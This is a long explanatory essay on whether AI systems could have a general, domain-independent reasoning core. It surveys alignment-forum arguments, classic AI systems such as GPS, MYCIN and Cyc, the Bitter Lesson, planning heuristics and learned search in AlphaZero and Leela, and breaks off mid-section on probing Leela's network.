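# What a general reasoning core in AI systems would consist of

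## What a general reasoning core would be, and why its contents matter

A general reasoning core is a hypothesized set of procedures that an AI system would use to reason in every domain, separate from its knowledge of each domain. It would use the same procedures for chemistry, contract law and chess, and only the facts would change. Several arguments about advanced AI depend on such a core existing, because a system with one could become competent in subjects its makers never trained it on.

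Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave one of these arguments in his 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*. Training adjusts a system until it does well on a set of tasks. Soares holds that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that a "simple logical structure" underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie countless facts about sharing out bags of apples. Systems with very different training should therefore converge on the same general competence. This convergence doesn't determine what a system uses its competence for, and Soares argues that nothing comparable draws its goals towards the ones its designers intended. Researchers call the match between those two sets of goals alignment. Soares infers that capabilities will generalize further than alignment, so once competence spreads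 far beyond the training tasks, the good behavior that training produced will not spread with it.

"Simple" in this argument describes a standard that good reasoning meets, not yet a mechanism for meeting it. The laws of arithmetic fit on a page, but the systems that follow them range from pocket calculators to schoolchildren with years of practice. Soares remarks that humans are not very lawful reasoners in an absolute sense, though they are far more lawful than chimpanzees. A large and messy reasoner could approximate a simple standard, so the argument needs an account of the mechanism. Soares also says that technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his expectation.

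### Generality as a threshold

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) makes the stronger claim that a system either has generality or lacks it. Ruthenis offers two analogies to make this more plausible. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, while a system that falls just short cannot, so at least one important capability is all or nothing. In probability theory, a short list of requirements for consistent reasoning under uncertainty uniquely determines the rules, so at least one part of good reasoning has a single correct form. Both standards are low, since a system needs very little machinery to be Turing-complete and the axioms of probability are simple.

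The argument for a general reasoning core is that any mind is smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to work with summaries, such as a market in place of a million traders or a strategy in place of a long list of chess moves. The objects at each level of summary follow their own rules, and a mind can't know in advance what the next level will be like, so it must be able to model anything. Ruthenis thinks humans can, apart from limits of memory and speed.

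The analogies show that properties of this sort exist, but not that reasoning is one of them. Turing-completeness concerns what a machine could compute with unlimited resources, whereas a useful reasoner has to finish in time. Ruthenis quotes a remark that algorithms such as AIXI, an idealized agent, solve the problem only in theory. A commenter on the post raised a different objection, that the threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low. Even computers with a single instruction pass it. If cognition is similar, the neural networks of 1995 may already have crossed the threshold, and we would learn little about what a system can do from knowing that it had crossed it.

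In the exchange that followed, Ruthenis answered that if one simple algorithm solved many kinds of problem efficiently at that scale, programmers would have found it by hand and would be using it in everything from calculators to image recognition. He thinks the general algorithm becomes useful only on top of a complicated world model and a set of heuristics, which are quick rules that guide a search towards promising options. This is a large concession, because it means that even on the binary view, someone who found the general algorithm would still have most of the work ahead of them.

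### Language models and the difficulty of recognizing a core

Most of the current evidence comes from language models. A language model is a program that takes text and estimates what comes next. By doing this repeatedly, it can write an essay or work through a problem. Its behavior depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large model. Pretraining sets the parameters by having the model predict huge quantities of text and nudging each number in whatever direction reduces the error. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, on examples chosen for some purpose, such as following instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task itself, a reward signal scores its attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

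A model trained this way can look general without having a core. Ruthenis gives the example of a model that learns from its input that the nonsense word "vulpnftj" equals −1, and then correctly answers that 3 plus vulpnftj is 2. The word had almost certainly never been used as a variable in the training text. But the model may just have a template for arithmetic with a slot for a variable's name, and above it more abstract templates for solving equations and for mathematical reasoning in general. It may have similar trees of templates for physics or literary analysis. Enough templates would cover nearly every subject people have written about. In 2023 Ruthenis believed that language models worked like this and had no mechanism for building new templates.

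Wide competence is therefore weak evidence for a core. Ruthenis argues that we could not even tell a very capable collection of templates from a system with a weak core by outward behavior, because the core's contribution would be lost among everything else. One commenter asked in response, *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, and whether the evidence for it was anything more than introspection. The objection is a good one, because if behavior cannot settle the matter for machines, it is hard to see how it could for people. The remaining option is to look at the mechanisms.

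### Five candidates for the contents

Researchers have proposed at least five things that a core might contain:

- Planning and search: trying out sequences of actions internally and picking one that reaches a goal.
- World modeling: building and using an internal representation from which the system can predict what follows from a state and an action.
- Abstraction: forming representations that keep what many cases share and drop the rest.
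- Self-monitoring and error correction: noticing that a line of reasoning has gone wrong and repairing it.
- Learning how to learn: getting better, through experience of many tasks, at picking up the next one.

These differ in how well they would transfer to a new domain. A search procedure can be applied unchanged to any subject, but it can be nearly useless if there are too many possibilities to try. A world model of a kitchen predicts nothing about a chemical plant, though the skill of building world models might transfer completely. A habit of rechecking each step can also transfer, but finding the bad step in a proof takes some knowledge of mathematics. The claim that "the core will generalize" is too vague to be true or false until someone specifies which of these the core contains.

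### Measuring a core

Advocates usually describe the core as small. "Small" or "compact" can refer to three different measures, so each use needs to specify which one. The first is program length, the number of lines of code or bits needed to write the procedure down. The second is the number of parameters in the trained model. The third is the size of a training update, meaning how much an existing model has to change before it reasons well.

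A system can be small by one measure and large by another. A few hundred lines of code, for example, can define and train a language model with billions of parameters. A tiny training update may greatly improve a model only because pretraining had already developed most of the ability, so the size of the update doesn't account for the earlier training it relied on.

A procedure is domain-independent if it can be applied to a new subject by supplying that subject's facts and rewriting nothing else. Any other part that must be rewritten is domain-specific structure, meaning facts, concepts, heuristics or rules of evaluation that help in one subject and not in others.

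A path-finding program of a few dozen lines shows how the test works. The program keeps a list of places it has reached but not yet explored. For each place, it adds the distance traveled from the start to the estimated distance remaining. It then takes the place with the lowest total, adds that place's neighbors to the list, and repeats until the place it takes is the goal. Suppose one junction is 4 km from the start and about 10 km from the goal, and another is 6 km from the start and about 5 km from the goal. The totals are 14 and 11, so the program explores the second junction first, although it is further from the start.

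This loop works on any road map. It also works on a sliding-tile puzzle, where a "place" is an arrangement of tiles and a "neighbor" is any arrangement one move away. But somebody has to supply the map or the puzzle's rules, as well as the estimate. Straight-line distance works well for roads. The puzzle has no straight lines, so the programmer might count the tiles that are out of place instead. It is not at all clear what to count when proving a theorem.

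The program can run without an estimate by treating every remaining distance as zero, but then it searches in all directions. With ten options at each step and a solution twenty steps away, there are 10²⁰ sequences to consider. So the loop passes the test, but much of what makes it usable on hard problems fails. Ruthenis describes general intelligence as, among other things, a "heuristics generator" that quickly produces good guidelines for acting in a new environment. In this example, a real core would have to come up with the distance estimate itself.

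### Three different claims about a "core"

People who speak of a simple core of intelligence may be making any of three claims.

One is that a short program that reasons exists. Someone could write it down, add facts about a subject, and get good answers. The path-finding loop is a very limited example.

Another is that some short learning rule grows a large reasoner. The rule's program is short, but what it produces after years of experience may be vast and full of domain-specific structure. Steven Byrnes (2025) defends this claim in *Foom & Doom 1*. He believes that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" is yet to be discovered, that language models lack it, and that the human cortex proves it possible. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, made of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. Even if the cortex is less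 uniform than he thinks, the genome is rather small and has to specify the whole brain's learning algorithm, which limits how long that algorithm can be.

The third claim is that a small part of a large trained model does the reasoning, while the rest stores knowledge. "Small" here refers to the number of parameters, or perhaps to the size of a training update. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has described a "cognitive core," a small model that can reason but lacks most memorized facts. This would be such a reasoning part, used as a separate model.

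Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others. The genome argument, if it works, supports a short learning rule. But the genome doesn't contain an adult's knowledge of engineering, and the argument doesn't show whether the adult brain has a small reasoning part. Similarly, the failure of every short reasoning program would not count against Byrnes's view, because he does not expect the reasoner that learning produces to be short.

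Neuroscientists also disagree about how short the learning rule could be. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts two views: either the brain is a messy collection of evolved mechanisms, each with at most some local learning, or a single learning algorithm accounts for most of what the brain does. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, divides a learning system into an architecture, a learning rule and the training signals that drive it. Its author has proposed that evolution built many highly specific training signals into the brain. On this intermediate view, a simple rule would come with a long list of evolved instructions about what to learn. The total would still have to fit in the genome, but it would be less simple than the rule alone, and someone who copied only the rule might get much less than a human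 mind.

### The argument from human evolution

Much of the confidence in a core comes from human history. According to the reference article *General intelligence*, humans share 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only about three times as large, yet they learn an enormous variety of subjects that chimpanzees do not. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares make the same case in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Our distant ancestors never dealt with skyscrapers or moon rockets, so natural selection could not have selected for those skills, but people still reached the moon. Whatever evolution did produce must therefore work far outside the conditions that shaped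 it. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal definition of generality, and see this as a reason for caution about building it.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts the history but explains it differently. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it, and the next generation inherits only slow genetic change. Humans also pass on what they learn through culture. Pope roughly estimates that a brain making two updates a second for twenty years makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while selection takes a single step. He calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the shared culture, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

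On this account, individual brains improved smoothly, and the sudden rise came when their learning began to accumulate across generations. Human breadth therefore comes more from an ever-wider range of things to learn from than from "some small architectural modification" in the brain. Pope argues that AI training has no equivalent bottleneck to remove, because developers already put most of their computing power into the learning itself. He allows for rapid progress by other routes, such as AI systems that do AI research or gather their own training data, but he rejects the expectation of a sudden jump in generality without a matching extension of the data.

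The numbers are rough because they depend on treating one update in a brain as worth about as much as one generation of selection, which is little more than a guess (Pope thinks the brain's update is probably better). The main point would survive a large error, and it weakens the evolution argument considerably. Nobody born into a band of hunter-gatherers reached the moon, because getting there took engineers who had centuries of accumulated physics to study. A general learner is still needed, since culture can pass on orbital mechanics only to a brain that is able to learn it, and selection never tested brains for that. Pope's account fits rather well with a short learning rule fed by very broad data, and much less well with a small added component that makes a mind general all at once.

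Pope and Byrnes really differ over how a system would handle a subject that no one has prepared for it. Byrnes expects a future system to work out industrial design for itself, as a person would, without a development project to adapt it to the job. Pope expects that a system will need new data from a domain to become competent in it, as scientific theory needs experiments. Since people also gather data as they work things out, the disagreement is partly one of degree, about how much a good reasoner can learn from limited data.

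## The General Problem Solver and the turn to expert knowledge

In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the first version of the General Problem Solver, the earliest serious attempt to build a general reasoning core as a program. They were in effect testing whether anyone could write a short program that reasons. The work grew out of their Logic Theory Machine, which proved theorems in symbolic logic. Newell wrote in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (1963) that they wanted to explore both the general mechanisms of problem-solving and the way humans solve problems.

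### Means-ends analysis

The program's method is means-ends analysis, which works backwards from the difference between what one has and what one wants. It runs as a loop:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and pick the most important difference between them.
2. Look in a table for an operator, meaning a possible action, that reduces this kind of difference.
3. Try to apply the operator. If the current state doesn't meet the operator's preconditions, make meeting them a new goal and go back to step 1.
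4. Once the operator has been applied, compare the new state with the goal again.

Since any goal can produce subgoals, the General Problem Solver builds a tree of goals and moves up and down it until the current state matches the original goal.

In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, three disks sit on peg A with the largest at the bottom, and the aim is to get all three onto peg C. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. Suppose a programmer has ranked the differences by disk size, so that a misplaced large disk matters most and a misplaced small disk least.

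At the start, the most important difference is that the large disk is on A instead of C. The table lists the operator "move the large disk to C," but the other two disks are in the way, so the program sets a subgoal of moving both to B. For that subgoal, the most important difference is the medium disk's position, but that disk can't move until the small one is out of its way. Nothing blocks the small disk, so the program moves it and then works back up through the suspended goals.

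| Move | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 1. Small disk from A to C | Free the medium disk to move to B |
| 2. Medium disk from A to B | Uncover the large disk |
| 3. Small disk from C to B | Empty peg C for the large disk |
| 4. Large disk from A to C | Remove the most important difference |
| 5. Small disk from B to A | Free the medium disk to move to C |
| 6. Medium disk from B to C | Remove the next difference |
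| 7. Small disk from A to C | Remove the last difference |

Seven moves is the minimum. Nobody gave the program this sequence, but the programmer's ranking helped a lot. If the programmer had ranked the small disk first, the program would have moved it straight to C, then had to move it off again before either of the other disks could get there. Most of what a person needs to realize to solve the puzzle is that the biggest disk should be dealt with first, and the programmer had already put that insight into the ranking.

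### What was general and what people wrote by hand

The loop contains nothing about disks. Newell's guide describes a core that deals only with objects, operators and differences in the abstract. Programmers had to write everything else in a separate "task environment" for each subject: the objects, the operators, the routines that detect differences, the ranking of those differences, and the table that connects each difference to useful operators. Modern automated planners still divide the work in a similar way.

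Newell also gives the sizes of the parts, which allows a rough comparison by program length. The core took up 4,700 words of computer memory. Symbolic logic needed another 2,100 words, and missionaries and cannibals, a puzzle about ferrying people across a river in a small boat, needed 900. Each subject therefore added between a fifth and a half as much program as the core. The puzzle also needed its own routine for carrying out moves, because the format used for logic didn't suit it. By this measure the core was compact, and it was domain-independent because programmers could reuse it unchanged.

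Ernst and Newell (1969) applied a later version of the General Problem Solver to eleven kinds of task in *GPS*, a book based on a 1966 thesis. These included the Tower of Hanoi, a water-jug puzzle, simple integrals, parsing sentences, completing series of letters and proving a theorem in predicate logic. This was impressive breadth for one program, but the problems were all small. One was to find a walk that crosses each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler used the number of bridges touching each piece of land to prove that no such walk exists. The program could only try crossing one bridge after another, and could not reason about whether a walk was possible.

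The General Problem Solver could not handle larger problems because the number of combinations grew too quickly, as it does in path-finding without a good distance estimate, and memory was tiny. Newell's version had at most 16,000 words of fast working space, and each goal used 100 to 150 of them, so there was room for at most 160 goals. Better differences would have reduced the search, but programmers had to think of them, which made a person the "heuristics generator", in Ruthenis's terms.

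### DENDRAL, MYCIN and the empty expert system

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, concluded that researchers had been looking in the wrong place for what makes a program powerful. With Joshua Lederberg, Bruce Buchanan and Carl Djerassi, he built DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. A chemical formula gives the number of atoms of each element but not how they connect, and there can be millions of possible arrangements. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) shows how the list of candidates for C₂₀H₄₃N changed as the programmers added one source of knowledge after another.

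| Knowledge added | Candidate structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

When only one candidate is left, the search method makes no difference. The general principles of chemistry removed only 16 percent of the structures that remained when the program applied them, while rules about one type of measurement removed over a million. The principles might have removed far more if the program had applied them first. Still, the last line of the table makes it hard to argue that the program most needed a better search procedure.

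Edward Shortliffe's MYCIN, from the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules that doctors helped write. Under a typical rule, if an organism has a certain shape, a certain reaction to staining and no need for oxygen, it probably belongs to a certain group. MYCIN reasoned by backward chaining. It took a possible conclusion, found the rules that could support it, and treated their conditions as new questions. It answered these using other rules where it could, and otherwise asked the doctor. This method closely resembles the General Problem Solver's use of subgoals but is considerably simpler. Lenat and Feigenbaum call MYCIN's reasoning system simple and partly ad hoc, and see its success as evidence that the rules mattered more than the reasoning system.

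William van Melle then removed the medical rules and kept the inference engine, the part that does the chaining. He called the result EMYCIN, for "empty" or "essential" MYCIN. Other teams added rules about lung function to make a program called PUFF, and rules about engineering analysis to make one called SACON. EMYCIN literally separated reasoning from knowledge, decades before anyone tried to measure such a separation inside a language model. The engine passed the test for domain independence, because its users supplied new rules and left the chaining alone. But it suited only problems that resemble diagnosis, where a system gathers evidence and chooses among conclusions listed in advance. Designing a bridge or planning a journey would have required a different engine.

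### The Knowledge Principle and the Breadth Hypothesis

Feigenbaum argued that the power of an intelligent program comes from its knowledge, not from its method of inference. He and Douglas Lenat developed this into the Knowledge Principle, which holds that a system performs at a high level "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear." This knowledge includes concepts, methods and heuristics as well as facts. They argued that only a small part of it can be generalized across domains without losing most of its power. They estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence in many useful tasks, and that doubling that number would take a system much of the way to expertise.

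The same paper also proposes the more radical "Knowledge Is All There Is" hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, intelligence requires no sophisticated control structure that researchers have yet to discover. Strategies for reasoning are also knowledge, and a standard procedure can apply them as it applies any other knowledge. A general reasoning core would then be an unremarkable procedure that researchers already had.

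Lenat and Feigenbaum also saw that expert systems did well inside their specialty but failed absurdly outside it. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that an old car with reddish spots had measles. People fail more gracefully, because an engineer who doesn't recognize a faulty circuit can fall back on general electronics, or compare it to plumbing and look for leaks. Their Breadth Hypothesis is that intelligent behavior in unexpected situations often requires falling back on more general knowledge, or drawing analogies to specific knowledge from distant subjects. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they had less evidence for this, so they called it a hypothesis instead of a principle.

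Experts had to acquire their knowledge somehow, so perhaps the core is whatever acquires it. Lenat had already tried to build programs that acquire knowledge themselves. AM started with 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics, and searched for interesting new concepts. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of processor time in half a dozen fields. Both produced surprising results before their progress faded. Lenat and Feigenbaum blamed the small amount of starting knowledge and thought the programs probably had enough methods. But a weak learning procedure would have produced much the same results, so neither program rules out that explanation.

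Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, made a deeper objection in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He thought Lenat and Feigenbaum had gone from broad claims about intelligence to detailed plans for a database without the theory needed to connect them, including an account of how the machine's symbols would come to mean anything and how their meaning would depend on the situation in which someone used them. A printed encyclopedia depends on readers who already live in the world it describes, and an electronic one would too, unless the machine also took part in that world. If Smith is right, adding knowledge to an empty reasoner is harder than EMYCIN made it seem, because what a fact means to a system depends partly on what the system can do with it.

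### What Cyc showed

Lenat responded by starting to build the database in the 1980s. His project, Cyc, aimed to write down the common sense that encyclopedia writers assume their readers already have, such as the fact that water flows downhill. The 1987 plan called for under a million "frames," or structured entries, which would take a decade, about two person-centuries of work and 50 million dollars. After that, Cyc was supposed to learn increasingly by reading, and eventually by making its own discoveries.

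Lenat and Marcus (2023) report in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that work on Cyc had taken 2,000 person-years, ten times the estimate, and produced tens of millions of handwritten assertions. People still checked each assertion by hand before adding it. Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, both thought highly of Cyc, but they acknowledge that its knowledge is often not deep and broad enough.

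Cyc can nevertheless do real reasoning. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a person who sees their daughter take her first step, and ask whether that person is smiling. Cyc can chain rules such as "daughters are children," "people love their children," "a first step is an important accomplishment," and "people smile when someone they love accomplishes something." It can print every step of the resulting argument, which is strong but not a proof, because each rule is true by default and has exceptions.

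Lenat's team wanted a logical language that could express nearly anything people say, including statements about what one person hopes another believes. A single general theorem prover can in principle draw conclusions from any set of statements in such a language, but it was far too slow, so the team wrote specialized reasoners, each with its own way of storing the relevant facts. Cyc had 20 of these in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. One handles relations that form chains, such as Austin being in Texas and Texas being in the United States, by storing all the consequences ahead of time. Another applies the quadratic formula, and another balances chemical equations. Cyc works on each problem by repeatedly running the most efficient reasoner that can make progress.

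The general theorem prover remained as a last resort. Lenat's team noticed that it had timed out on over a million consecutive queries, and they switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper. According to Lenat, the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to write a general reasoner and then add facts. Lenat and Marcus describe the search for a fast general-purpose algorithm over such a rich logic as a trap, and say that one "probably doesn't exist." But there are reasons not to generalize from this result. The theorem prover only received queries that the specialists had failed to answer, and it had to work with an unusually demanding logic and an enormous database. Some of the specialists are also fairly general, since chains of relations occur in every subject, and the procedure that chooses among them is completely general.

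The result is nearly as hard to reconcile with the "Knowledge Is All There Is" hypothesis. Applying a standard evaluator to a large body of knowledge was not enough, and the team kept having to write new inference methods. When Cyc was too slow in a new application, they asked human experts how they avoided such laborious reasoning, and often built another reasoner from the answer. Lenat could have counted these reasoners as more knowledge, but then the clear line between knowledge and reasoning in EMYCIN would divide Cyc's reasoning methods themselves, and most of what makes Cyc fast would be on the domain-specific side.

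Nearly all of this evidence comes from the people who built Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception elsewhere as lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed.

### The Bitter Lesson

By then most of the field had gone in another direction. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, argues that seventy years of research favor general methods that can use more computing power. He thinks that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first and feels satisfying, but that progress then levels off, computing gets much cheaper, and a simpler method overtakes theirs.

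His examples include chess, where deep search beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 while most specialists were trying to capture human understanding of the game, and Go, where much the same thing happened twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that encoded knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex," so designers should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover this complexity, and he names two, search and learning.

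Sutton's examples are persuasive, but they somewhat favor his argument. Board games have exact rules, and a program can play itself millions of times, while speech and vision have vast amounts of data. A field in which every experiment takes months might lead to a different conclusion. Vision networks also have some built-in structure, including convolution, which applies the same detector all over an image. Sutton mentions this but treats it as a minor exception.

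Sutton's essay objects mainly to people supplying the knowledge, so it is less of a defeat for the Knowledge Principle than it may seem. He does not suggest that DENDRAL could have worked without its knowledge of chemistry. Go programs learned through self-play to estimate how good a position is, and this estimate guides the search as the distance estimate does in path-finding. The same learning procedure can be used for chess, but it has to learn a new estimate because the one for Go is useless there. So a general method produced domain-specific structure, and probably a great deal of it.

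Sutton's argument supports the idea of a short learning rule that produces a large reasoner, but it gives very little indication of how that reasoner would be structured. It is equally consistent with two outcomes. Training could produce a single reasoning procedure that draws on a separate store of facts, as EMYCIN did with its rules, or it could produce thousands of learned specialists, comparable to those Lenat's team built by hand.

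## Planning and search

Planning means working out a sequence of actions before taking any of them. The General Problem Solver did this with means-ends analysis. In the form that modern planners use, a planning problem has three parts:

- States: a state lists the facts that hold at some moment, such as "the truck is in Paris."
- Actions: each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. Driving from Paris to London requires a truck in Paris. It adds "the truck is in London" and deletes "the truck is in Paris."
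- A goal: the facts that must hold at the end.

A plan is any sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state where the goal holds.

Deciding whether a plan exists is, in general, PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Almost all computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for them. If they are right, no planner can be fast on every problem, and a planning core could at best be fast on the kinds that usually come up. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that even Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse, is PSPACE-complete.

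### A* and heuristics from relaxation

The path-finding program described earlier is an algorithm called A*. In standard notation, the score it gives each place n is

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the cost so far and h is the estimate of the cost remaining. If h never overestimates, A* has found a shortest route when it takes the goal off its list, because every unfinished route has a score at least as high and will turn out no shorter than its score.

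For roads, a programmer supplied h. A domain-independent planner can calculate h from the descriptions of the actions by relaxation, which means solving an easier version of the problem. A common method is to assume that actions never delete facts. Once a fact becomes true it stays true, so a truck that drives from one town to the next is then in both.

Suppose four towns, W, X, Y and Z, lie along a road in that order. A truck is in X, a parcel is in Z, and the goal is to get the parcel to X. Driving to a neighboring town, loading and unloading each take one step. The planner calculates how many steps it takes to make each fact true, starting from the facts that are already true.

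| Fact | Cheapest way to make it true | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Truck in X | Already true | 0 |
| Truck in Y | Drive from X | 1 |
| Truck in Z | Drive from Y | 2 |
| Parcel in truck | Load in Z, which needs the truck in Z | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Parcel in X | Unload in X, which needs the parcel in the truck and the truck in X | 1 + 3 + 0 = 4 |

So h is 4. The true value is 6, because the truck has to drive back through Y to X, whereas in the relaxed problem it is still at X.

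The truck can start by driving to Y or to W. Repeating the calculation from Y gives h = 4, so f = 1 + 4 = 5. Repeating it from W gives h = 6, so f = 1 + 6 = 7. The planner therefore explores Y first, although nobody specified which direction leads to the parcel.

This version of the heuristic is called h_add because it adds up the estimates for an action's preconditions as if the planner had to achieve each one separately. From W, it counts the drive to X twice, once on the way to the parcel and once for unloading there. It can therefore overestimate, so a planner that uses it is no longer guaranteed to find a shortest plan.

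The estimates are still surprisingly good. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) ranked problems from three domains by h_add and by the length of the shortest plan. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.931, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A neural network they designed for the task and trained on other domains reached only 0.400. The problems were small, with shortest plans of at most 12 steps, and in a delivery domain, counting the unmet goals worked equally well. But h_add needed no training and used only the starting state, the goal and the list of actions.

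### Wentworth's argument for learned search

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that training will tend to produce general-purpose search inside neural networks. The argument has five premises:

1. General-purpose search is possible. It takes in any goal from a wide range and returns a plan. Wentworth calls this "retargetable," since the same process will plan for a different goal if it receives one. It doesn't have to generate whole plans and throw out the bad ones. A person planning a shopping trip might find a free hour, then choose a store near where they will be, and leave the route for later.
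2. General methods can generate heuristics. Relaxation is an example.
3. Heuristics depend on the environment more than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with most road trips, whatever the destination, and a busy person does well to settle the time first for nearly any kind of plan.
4. Training favors compact solutions. The measure here is the number of parameters that a solution needs. If it needs fewer, the rest can vary freely, so more settings of the network implement that solution and training is more likely to find one of them.
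5. Search can call itself. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle might contain a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. One retargetable procedure can find both, which takes fewer parameters than a separate procedure for each.

Wentworth concludes that a network trained on varied problems should contain retargetable search, if its architecture can express it. He regards search as one part of problem-solving, alongside gathering information, building models and carrying out plans.

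Classical planners show that retargetable search is possible, since they accept any goal written in the standard form. They also show that a general method can produce heuristics, though the quality of those heuristics varies a lot between domains. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested LAMA, a planner that relies heavily on relaxation, on 45 problems from each of eight domains. It solved all 45 elevator-scheduling problems but only 15 in Spanner, where a worker collects spanners on the way to a gate and uses them to tighten nuts. Each spanner works once, and the worker can't go back for more. The relaxation ignores deletions, so a used spanner stays usable and one seems to be enough for every nut. The heuristic therefore gives LAMA no reason to pick up the others, which probably explains much of its trouble.

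Relaxation, such as ignoring the facts an action deletes, also requires a description of the action. Outside puzzles and games, a planner usually has to learn that description.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

Game-playing programs are a harder test of the premise that heuristics depend mostly on the environment. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi using the same procedure for all three, Monte Carlo tree search. A neural network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability for each move, indicating how promising it looks, and a value, which predicts the result of the game. The search uses these to build a tree of possible continuations. At each position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest score:

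score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the current position, and n is the number of times the search has tried the move. The constant c sets how much the search favors moves it has rarely tried.

With c = 1 and N = 100, a move with Q = 0.60 and P = 0.20 that the program has tried 60 times scores about 0.63. A move with Q = 0.50 and P = 0.30 that it has tried only 10 times scores about 0.77, so the program tries that move next, even though its Q is lower. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

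The search also trains the network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes this for Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a strong chess program that follows AlphaZero's design. Leela plays against itself, and the network learns to predict how often the search tried each move and who won. A better network improves the search, which then provides better examples for the network. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, runs the same kind of search on a learned model of the game, so its search doesn't need the rules. It also learned to play Atari video games.

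The search procedure is a short, domain-independent program. The domain-specific structure is in the networks, which DeepMind trained separately for each game. The Leela network that researchers have studied most has 109 million parameters.

The values also depend on the goal. A network that predicts who will win at chess would badly mislead a player in the variant where players try to lose all their pieces. Some of what it has learned, such as which squares a knight can reach, would still be useful. Wentworth's premise therefore seems right about facts and constraints, but much less so about judgments of how good a position is. AlphaZero can generate heuristics for a new game only by playing it a huge number of times.

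### Does training favor search?

*Searching for Search*, an essay by researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, questions the premise about compactness. A program that searches for good chess openings can be much shorter than a book of openings, but it takes more computation to run. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform before producing an output. Its layers also don't share parameters, so if a search needs to evaluate positions at five stages, the network has to learn to do so five times, in five places, and much of the saving in parameters disappears. The essay concedes that transformers may simply use "a giant bag of heuristics."

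These objections apply mainly to a single pass through a transformer. A language model that writes out its reasoning can take many more steps, and some other networks apply the same layers repeatedly. Still, the objections mean that the argument from compactness can't settle the matter without evidence from inside trained networks.

Researchers do this mainly with probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a piece of information, such as a future move, from a network's activations, the numbers the network calculates while processing an input. In an intervention, researchers change the activations and measure the effect on the output. Probes alone are weak evidence, since a network may contain information that it never uses. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore counts a location in a language model as a causally active planning site only if replacing the activations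 there redirects the output towards a different rhyme.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used both methods on Leela's network with the external search switched off, so any looking ahead had to happen within its 15 layers. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly in a way that changed the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker version. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time.

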